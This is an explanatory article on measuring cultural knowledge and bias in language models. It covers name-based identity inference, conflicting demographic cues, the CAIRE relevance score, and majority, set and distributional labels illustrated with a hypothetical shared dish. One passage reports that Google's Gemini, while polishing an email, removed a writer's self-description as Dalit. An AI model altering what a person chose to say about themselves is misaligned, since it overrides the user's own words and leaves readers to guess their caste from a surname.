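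Names mislead for many reasons. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Many Chinese people use a Western name at work, and colonial authorities forced Western names on Indigenous people in the United States, Canada and Australia. Religious names are common on every continent. Gautam and colleagues repeat a sociologist's 1981 advice that inferences from names should apply "to the givers of these names, not to their bearers". If immigrant parents in Berlin name their daughter Emma, the name is evidence of what they wanted for her, but not of which culture she will consider her own.

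The error rates also differ between groups. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared name-based software's classifications with the self-reported identities of nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles, mostly in the United States. The software misclassified 55% to 75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. A researcher who used such software to measure discrimination would miss many of the people most likely to experience it. These error rates apply only to similar groups of people, so someone who wanted to use the software in India would first have to ask Indians how they identify.

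### Guessing a nationality

Recent systems guess better. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a method that has a language model recall famous people instead of analysing the name.

1. One prompt asks for up to four politicians, scientists or other public figures with the same or a similar name. A second asks for up to four athletes or entertainers.
2. A program counts the nationalities of the people recalled, and the most frequent one becomes the answer.
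3. If the model recalls nobody, which happens for 17% to 18% of names, it guesses the nationality directly.

The method chose the right nationality out of 99 for 81.7% of the names. The names and labels come from name2nat, a dataset built from Wikipedia biographies, so the model may sometimes have recalled the person whose name was in the test. It would probably do worse on people who aren't famous.

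Inoshita also left out 74 of the dataset's 173 nationalities because each had fewer than 500 names, so anyone from those countries would always get a wrong answer. The other 99 were capped at 800 names each, so large countries hardly outnumber small ones. That is fair for comparing methods, but real populations differ more in size, and those differences affect what a name shows about nationality.

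Suppose 2% of Turkish citizens and 0.1% of German citizens have the surname Yılmaz, and nobody has both citizenships.

| Population | Turkish citizens called Yılmaz | German citizens called Yılmaz | Chance that a Yılmaz is a Turkish citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset with 10,000 people from each country | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| German town with 5,000 Turkish and 95,000 German citizens | 100 | 95 | 51% |

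The name and the two rates are the same in both rows, but the guess "Turkish" is very likely to be right in the dataset and only slightly more likely to be right than wrong in the town. A program that labelled everyone called Yılmaz as Turkish would mislabel 95 of the town's German citizens, whose neighbours may already have made the same mistake.

### One identity, several cues

Researchers often use a name to signal the user's group when they test how a model treats different groups. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether other signals lead to the same conclusions. Both mainly used American categories of race, gender or age, so their numbers don't apply directly to national cultures.

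*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law, where the user's race should not have affected the answers. The researchers indicated race with a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and also asked the models to infer it. The table shows how often two of the models inferred that the user was Black when the cue was meant to suggest it.

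| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, from three different lists | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

The models usually didn't label a person as Black, even when given names that researchers had chosen as strongly associated with Black Americans. They could also answer "unknown", which is often the most sensible reply to a first name.

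The cues led to contradictory findings about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one cue produced higher outcomes for Black users than for white users while another produced lower ones. In 32.4% of cases, a researcher who used a single cue would have reached a conclusion about race opposite to that of most of the other cues. This is partly because a cue does more than signal identity. Dialect changes the wording of the request, and earlier conversations add text on other subjects. One model, OLMo2-7B, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect still changed its answers.

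Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models. They report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, much higher than the average of 0.49 between dialect and the other cues in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Dialect wasn't among the six cues, and the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which tend to agree under any cue because some symptoms clearly need a doctor and others don't, while Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes each cue caused.

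Even with these high correlations, conclusions about groups depended on the cue. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. When users stated their group in their own message, the models treated groups significantly differently in 20 of the 24. When a name appeared in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before a conversation), they did so in only one, so a researcher who tested only names would have reported almost no bias.

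Pawar and colleagues' results are based on names, so they may not hold for users who reveal their background by writing in Bengali or mentioning a local festival.

### When the person says otherwise

Suppose Deniz Yılmaz is one of the 95 German citizens in the town, and says so. A program that labelled Deniz Turkish made the more likely guess from the name alone, but the guess was wrong. The 51% figure still holds for people called Yılmaz in that town. For Deniz, it was only a reason to expect a particular answer, and it stopped being useful once Deniz had answered.

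How much a person's own answer counts depends on what the label records. If it records citizenship, the correct label depends on the state's records, and Deniz could be mistaken. If it records ancestry, family records might contradict what Deniz says. Many Native American nations set their own rules for citizenship, so an individual's claim isn't enough, much as communities claim authority over museum records that describe them. But if the label records which culture Deniz identifies with, Deniz's answer is the best evidence available. People can lie about this or change their minds, but a surname can't show whether they have.

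Gautam and colleagues go further and consider it unacceptable to infer anyone's identity from a name. They accept research into how people or models perceive names, which includes much of the work on discrimination, since an employer can reject an application because of the name without knowing how the applicant identifies. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students, found that models assigned higher status to East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, when they had a Western first name. A new first name doesn't change a student's heritage, so this result is about perception and would hold even if every identity label in the study were doubtful.

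Models can also override what people say about themselves. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini polished an email that introduced its writer as "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". Gemini kept the surname but removed "Dalit". Dalits belong to castes that others have treated as untouchable, and many use the word with pride. People in India often guess caste from surnames, so the rewrite left readers to infer from "Kamble" what the writer had chosen to tell them. In another text, Gemini changed a "Dalit doctor" into a doctor who treats marginalised communities. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

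## How can a benchmark record more than one cultural view?

A benchmark that stores one country per item can't record that a dish belongs to two cultures, or that it belongs more to one than to another. *CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic measure that scores an image separately for each culture on a list. The user writes the list in ordinary words, and it can include countries, religions, Indian states, Indonesian cities, or a people such as the Tatars, who had no code of their own in BORSCH.

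CAIRE works in four steps.

1. A model that can compare pictures with words searches BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with 6 million entries, for the 20 pictures most similar to the image.
2. Those pictures belong to various entries. The program chooses the entry whose name fits the image best.
3. It fetches the Wikipedia article for that entry.
4. A second model reads the article, looks at the image, and rates its relevance to one culture at a time, from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("highly relevant").

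One test image shows a decorated egg. The pictures similar to it belonged to entries such as Easter, Romania, Ukraine and pysanka, a Slavic decorated egg. "Pysanka" fitted best, narrowly ahead of "Easter" (0.524 against 0.516). If "Easter" had scored higher, the second model would have received text about a festival that people celebrate in most of the world.

The second model rates each culture independently, so a high score for Ukraine doesn't lower the score for Romania. But a culture gets no score if the user leaves it off the list. If the user lists a culture that the Wikipedia article doesn't mention, its score depends on what the second model already associates with that culture.

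### What 200 annotators confirmed

To compare the scores with people's judgement, the researchers recruited 200 annotators, 20 from each of ten countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria. The 400 images showed things that exist in every culture, such as breakfasts, funerals and head coverings. Half were photographs and half came from an image generator. Annotators rated how relevant each image they saw was to their own country, so only Nigerian annotators judged an image's relevance to Nigeria.

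The researchers averaged the ratings within each country and compared these averages with CAIRE's ratings. They also compared people's ratings with those that Qwen2.5-VL, the model CAIRE uses, gave without the search and the Wikipedia article. The last column of the table shows results from a different test on rare items.

| | Correlation with people, photographs | Correlation with people, generated images | F1, rare items |
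|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-VL in CAIRE | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.655 |

A correlation of 0.66 means the scores account for roughly 44% (0.66²) of the variation in people's average ratings, and a correlation of 0.56 means roughly 31%. The correlation would be just as high if every score were two points too high, yet Yayavaram and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that the scores themselves are close to people's.

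The averages also hide disagreement. Twenty Egyptians who all choose 3 have the same average as ten who choose 1 and ten who choose 5. And "relevance" doesn't specify how an item is related to a culture, so a photograph of a teapot could get a 5 for both Britain and China for different reasons.

For the rare items, Yayavaram and colleagues had GPT-4o list 68 things that are obscure but important to some culture, and name the cultures each is relevant to. The labels for azulejos, a kind of decorated tile, are Portugal, Spain, Brazil, Morocco and Mexico. The researchers checked each item and its labels against a Wikipedia article. They counted a CAIRE score of 4 or 5 as a prediction that the item is relevant to the culture.

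CAIRE raised the F1 score on these items by 0.245, but the correlation with people's judgments by only 0.04 to 0.05. As the researchers suggest, an encyclopedia probably helps more with obscure items than with everyday ones such as breakfasts. But the labels also passed a check against Wikipedia, which CAIRE reads and the unaided model doesn't. If an article omitted a people who make the same tiles, the label and CAIRE could both omit them, and CAIRE would be marked right. The best result, 0.689, came from a model that read the article without seeing the image. The test is therefore good evidence that CAIRE can find the right article and extract cultures from it, but weak evidence that members of those cultures would agree.

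### One dish, two pools, two models

CAIRE still reduces each country's opinion to one number. A benchmark can keep more of what people said, and how much it keeps can change which model scores better.

Suppose torka is a stuffed flatbread that people eat in two neighbouring countries, Arvia and Belmar. Ten Arvians and ten Belmarians answer the question "Which country do you most associate with torka?" Researchers also ask two models the same question 20 times each, with some randomness so that the answers can vary.

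| | Answered "Arvia" | Answered "Belmar" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Arvians | 9 | 1 |
| Ten Belmarians | 3 | 7 |
| All twenty people | 12 | 8 |
| Model X | 19 | 1 |
| Model Y | 9 | 11 |

A majority label stores only "Arvia", and a model is right if "Arvia" is its most frequent answer. A set label stores every country named by at least a fifth of the people, which here means both Arvia and Belmar. Applying the same rule to the models' answers gives {Arvia} for X and {Arvia, Belmar} for Y. The Jaccard score measures how much each model's set overlaps with the set label.

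A distributional label stores the shares themselves, 60% and 40%. The simplest way to score a model against it is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the model's shares and the people's. For Model X this is |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.70. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst result. Scores by pool use the same distance but compare the model with the Arvians and the Belmarians separately.

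| Format | Stored answer | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Arvia | right | wrong | X |
| Set label (Jaccard, higher is better) | Arvia, Belmar | 0.50 | 1.00 | Y |
| Distribution (distance, lower is better) | 60% / 40% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Y |
| Arvian pool (distance) | 90% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | X |
| Belmarian pool (distance) | 30% / 70% | 1.30 | 0.30 | Y |

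The ranking reverses even though the people's and models' answers stay the same. The majority label leaves out the answers of eight of the 20 people, and it would have been "Belmar" if the researchers had asked 30 Belmarians with the same split of opinion. The set label treats a country named by eight people the same as one named by twelve. The distribution records the share of people who gave each answer, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is mainly between Arvians and Belmarians. Only the scores by pool show that Model X answers almost exactly as Arvians do and very differently from Belmarians.

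The comparison also depends on whether the models' answers are sampled with randomness. Without it, each model would probably give its most likely answer every time. Model X's distance from the combined distribution would then be 0.80 and Model Y's 1.20, so X would also score better on the distribution. A benchmark that scores distributions therefore has to specify how it obtains each model's answer shares.

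### Choosing a distance

Researchers use several other distances, and they punish different mistakes. The Brier score squares the differences before adding them, so one large error costs more than several small ones. On the combined distribution, Model X scores 0.245 and Model Y scores 0.045. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses logarithms:

KL = Σ h ln(h / p)

Here h is the share of people who gave an answer, p is the model's share for the same answer, and the sum covers all the answers. Model X scores 0.56 and Model Y scores 0.05. If a model never gives an answer that at least one person gave, p is zero and the divergence is infinite, which is a severe penalty for missing a view that one person in 20 holds.

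For ratings, the distance between a model's answers and people's should account for the order of the scale. If everyone rates a custom 2 out of 5 for offensiveness, a model that predicts 3 is nearly right and one that predicts 5 is far off, but both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, which gives 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

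*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which scored predictions with the Manhattan distance for categories and the Wasserstein distance for ratings. The organisers had previously used cross-entropy, but abandoned it after research found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For example, a perfect prediction gets a cross-entropy of 0 only when people are unanimous, and an exact prediction of a 60–40 split gets 0.67.

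A second task in the competition was to predict how each annotator would answer, which is stricter than predicting the shares. If Ana and Ben say yes and Cem and Dua say no, a model that predicts the reverse for all four gets the shares exactly right but every individual answer wrong. The rankings for the two tasks were largely similar, and the three best teams predicted individual answers first and then added them up.

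The winning team found that an annotator's earlier answers helped a great deal and that demographic information hardly helped, though another team's system did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. The datasets concern irony, sarcasm and the meaning of sentences, so the result may not apply to dishes. All the annotators in the test had appeared in the training data, so the test did not measure how well the systems predict the answers of new annotators.

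The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained one version of a model on each pair's majority label and another on the full distribution of its labels.

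| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Calibration error against the majority (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from people's answers (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |

The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. Calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 62% of people choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 62%, the model accurately reflects people's opinions. But under a majority label that answer is simply correct, so the model counts as underconfident.

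*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) treats the distribution of labels as the correct training target and a single label as a simplified approximation of it. This approach suits questions about emblems and offence, but not a question about where people first made torka.

### Juries and three kinds of pluralism

Scoring by pool has a precedent in content moderation, where people also disagree along group lines. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer of a classifier choose whose views it should follow by specifying a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from its training data, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition, which also shows how often a different draw would have changed the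 result.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries that would judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times as large as on the juries implied by the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications. A benchmark maker could likewise fill a jury with six Arvians and six Belmarians, and would at least have to state the proportions openly.

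The system predicts each juror's rating rather than a group's, so two Belmarian jurors can disagree. However, its verdicts consist of predictions, which were on average 0.62 points away from the jurors' real ratings, compared with 1.05 points for a standard model. That is a clear improvement for a moderation tool, but a reference label needs the jurors' actual answers, just as a model's guess about Thai customs needs confirmation from Thais.

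*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent more than one view. They lead to quite different behaviour on the torka question.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers in one reply, for example that Arvians mostly think of torka as Arvian and Belmarians mostly think of it as Belmarian. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable.
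- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a particular perspective on request, so it gives the usual Belmarian answer when asked for a Belmarian view.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a population does, so it names Arvia 60% of the time.

Distributional labels test distributional pluralism, which suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. But a model can do well on them without being much use to someone who asks once. A model that matches a 60/40 label would answer "Arvia" to six users in ten and "Belmar" to the other four, and none would learn that there is another view. For an ordinary question about a shared dish, an Overton reply is more informative, and a benchmark can score it by extracting the countries it mentions and comparing them with the countries in a set label. Scores by pool can test steerability if the researchers repeat the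 question for each pool and name the country in the prompt.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models to be helpful assistants tended to move them away from the distribution of people's answers. On survey questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance (a symmetric relative of KL) between Google's Gemma model and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present several perspectives on its own.

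*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still organises the field around the three definitions, and names two collections of opinion-survey questions as the usual tests of the distributional kind. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) calls the definitions useful starting points but objects that they say too little about how values are organised in a society, including who has the power to make a view count. The objection also applies to torka, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether two equal neighbours disagree or one country's restaurants have made its version famous abroad.

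### Labels that name the relation and the source

All the formats so far record answers to one question. A fuller label would record several claims about the item, each with its relation and source. If historians had found an early recipe for torka and Arvia had put the dish on a national register, the entry could look like this.

| Relation | Answer | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emblem, according to Arvians | Arvia | 9 of 10 people asked in Arvia, 2026 |
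| Emblem, according to Belmarians | Belmar | 7 of 10 people asked in Belmar, 2026 |
| Earliest known recipe | Belmar | A cookbook printed in 1790 |
| Official listing | Arvia | Arvia's heritage register, 2015 |

The four rows don't contradict one another, although two name Arvia and two name Belmar. Each can become a separate question, such as "In which country was the earliest known recipe for torka printed?", and a program can mark the reply right or wrong. If somebody finds an older cookbook, only one row changes. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks record ambiguity, dispute and dissent as data, though they don't specify a format.

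The main drawback is that few people ask such precise questions. A user is more likely to type "Where is torka from?" A benchmark could also include that question and mark down replies that disagree with the rows, such as one stating that torka is Arvian and Belmarians merely copied it.

Naming the relation also helps avoid false balance, presenting a wrong claim as one respectable view among several. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger, but their definitions don't fully prevent it. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Under the second condition, a popular but false story about a dish's origin counts as reasonable.

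Suppose half of a British pool believes that tea drinking began in India. A distributional label would reward a model for answering "India" half the time, even though the oldest known remains of brewed tea come from China. The label would measure how well the model predicts British beliefs. A designer should therefore apply only the evidence condition to origins and only the agreement condition to emblems. The benchmark can record the British belief in a separate row, marked as a belief.

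When the evidence about an item's origin is inconclusive, the label can list the possible origins with the evidence for each. This is close to Sorensen and colleagues' suggestion to present the support or certainty for every answer. A model shouldn't lose points for expressing doubt that historians share. But a government's insistence that a dish is its own doesn't make archaeological evidence less certain. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* sets a similar limit on pluralism more generally: "Not every expressed preference should be surfaced, weighted, or enacted."

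### How many people does it take?

Keeping every view seems expensive because it takes many raters to estimate reliably what share of people hold each one. Most benchmarks use between one and five raters per item, according to Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). Majority labels from small pools, such as NORMVIZ's three annotators, are also unreliable, but storing only one answer hides the unreliability.

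Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find out how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. They fitted the simulations to five sets of real judgements, including one on offensive language from raters in 21 countries. In each run they simulated human answers, a model that answered just as the people did, and a second model with some noise added. They then checked whether a test with a given number of items and raters could reliably detect the difference between the models.

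For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough with at least one of the measures tested, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Extra items tend to help more than extra raters when a benchmark scores models against the majority rating, but extra raters help more when it scores them against the distribution of ratings.

By that standard, some cultural benchmarks already collect enough answers to report distributions. BLEnD collected at least five answers to each of 500 questions per country, or at least 2,500 answers per country. The same number could provide 20 answers to each of 125 questions. Covering fewer topics would be a real loss, but the benchmark would show how far people agree on each one.

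The figure of 1,000 is probably optimistic for a benchmark that has to separate models of similar quality. It is also based on the assumption that a rater's answers to different items are independent. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits, such as strictness, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten answers per item are too few for many common measures.

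The number of people needed also depends on what the designer wants to learn. In Kohli's experiments, distributions from about ten people gave most of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but teaching a model which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 people. These numbers apply to three-way judgements about sentences, and Kohli expects only the general pattern to hold elsewhere.

A designer can save money by asking five people about each item and recruiting more only where they disagree, but this can miss minority views. If a fifth of the population holds another view, five randomly chosen people will all give the majority's answer 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For questions about where an item originated, hiring a historian is a better use of the money.

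When few people are available, as BLEnD found for North Korea, the label should give a count such as "four of five" rather than "80%", so that readers can see how small the pool is.

### Camps inside a country

Scoring each pool separately can still hide disagreement within a pool. If half the Belmarians say an item belongs to Belmar and half say Arvia, an average for Belmar hides this split, which may follow region, religion or age. The distribution of answers shows the split, but not which groups gave which answer.

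Suppose half of the annotators regard torka as a national dish and half regard a soup as one. The same people may have said yes to both, or each half may have chosen a different dish, but the distribution of answers for each dish is the same in both cases. To distinguish the cases, a designer has to publish each person's answers under an anonymous number, as the organizers of the Learning with Disagreements competition do in their datasets. Others can then use consensus theory to look for more than one set of shared answers.

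Small groups need deliberate recruitment. If a minority makes up a fifth of Belmar, a random pool of 20 people will contain about four of its members, too few for a separate score. The designer can instead recruit 20 people from the minority and 20 from the majority, report a score for each group, and weight the scores by 0.2 and 0.8 in any figure for the whole country. This works only for divisions that somebody thought of in advance. Publishing each person's region, age and religion would help others find further divisions, but in a small community those details could also identify the person.

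### The demand for one number

People who choose a model usually want a single score rather than a table with a row for every pool. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may combine its scores if it publishes all of them and states the rule it used. They suggest a family of rules that ranges from the plain average, which lets a gain for one group offset a loss for another, to the score of the worst-served group.

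The choice of rule matters for torka. The table uses the distances from the two pools, so lower is better.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pools count equally | 0.70 | 0.60 | Y |
| Only the worse result counts | 1.30 | 0.90 | Y |
| Pools count by population, with four Arvians for every Belmarian | 0.34 | 0.78 | X |

Each rule can be defended, but none is neutral. Weighting by population treats every person equally, but Belmar then has almost no effect on a model's score. Reporting only a majority score also means choosing a rule, but without stating it.

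Real rankings also differ between groups of people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how different groups ranked general-purpose models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A benchmark that divides people only by ethnicity or nationality could therefore miss the largest differences.

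Language may matter even more. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages from Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Five separate rankings could account for over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking by the same standard.

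That contrast is less striking than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it well. Two rankings in opposite order could cover nearly every vote without describing any real group. Voters who shared a language agreed with one another much more than voters grouped at random, which is better evidence of real group differences. But some of the differences between language groups may reflect how well a model writes Arabic rather than what Arabic speakers value.

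A headline score is still useful for a first comparison, as long as the scores it combines are also available. A company that wants a model for customers in Belmar can then ignore the headline score and choose Model Y, while one that sells only in Arvia can choose Model X.
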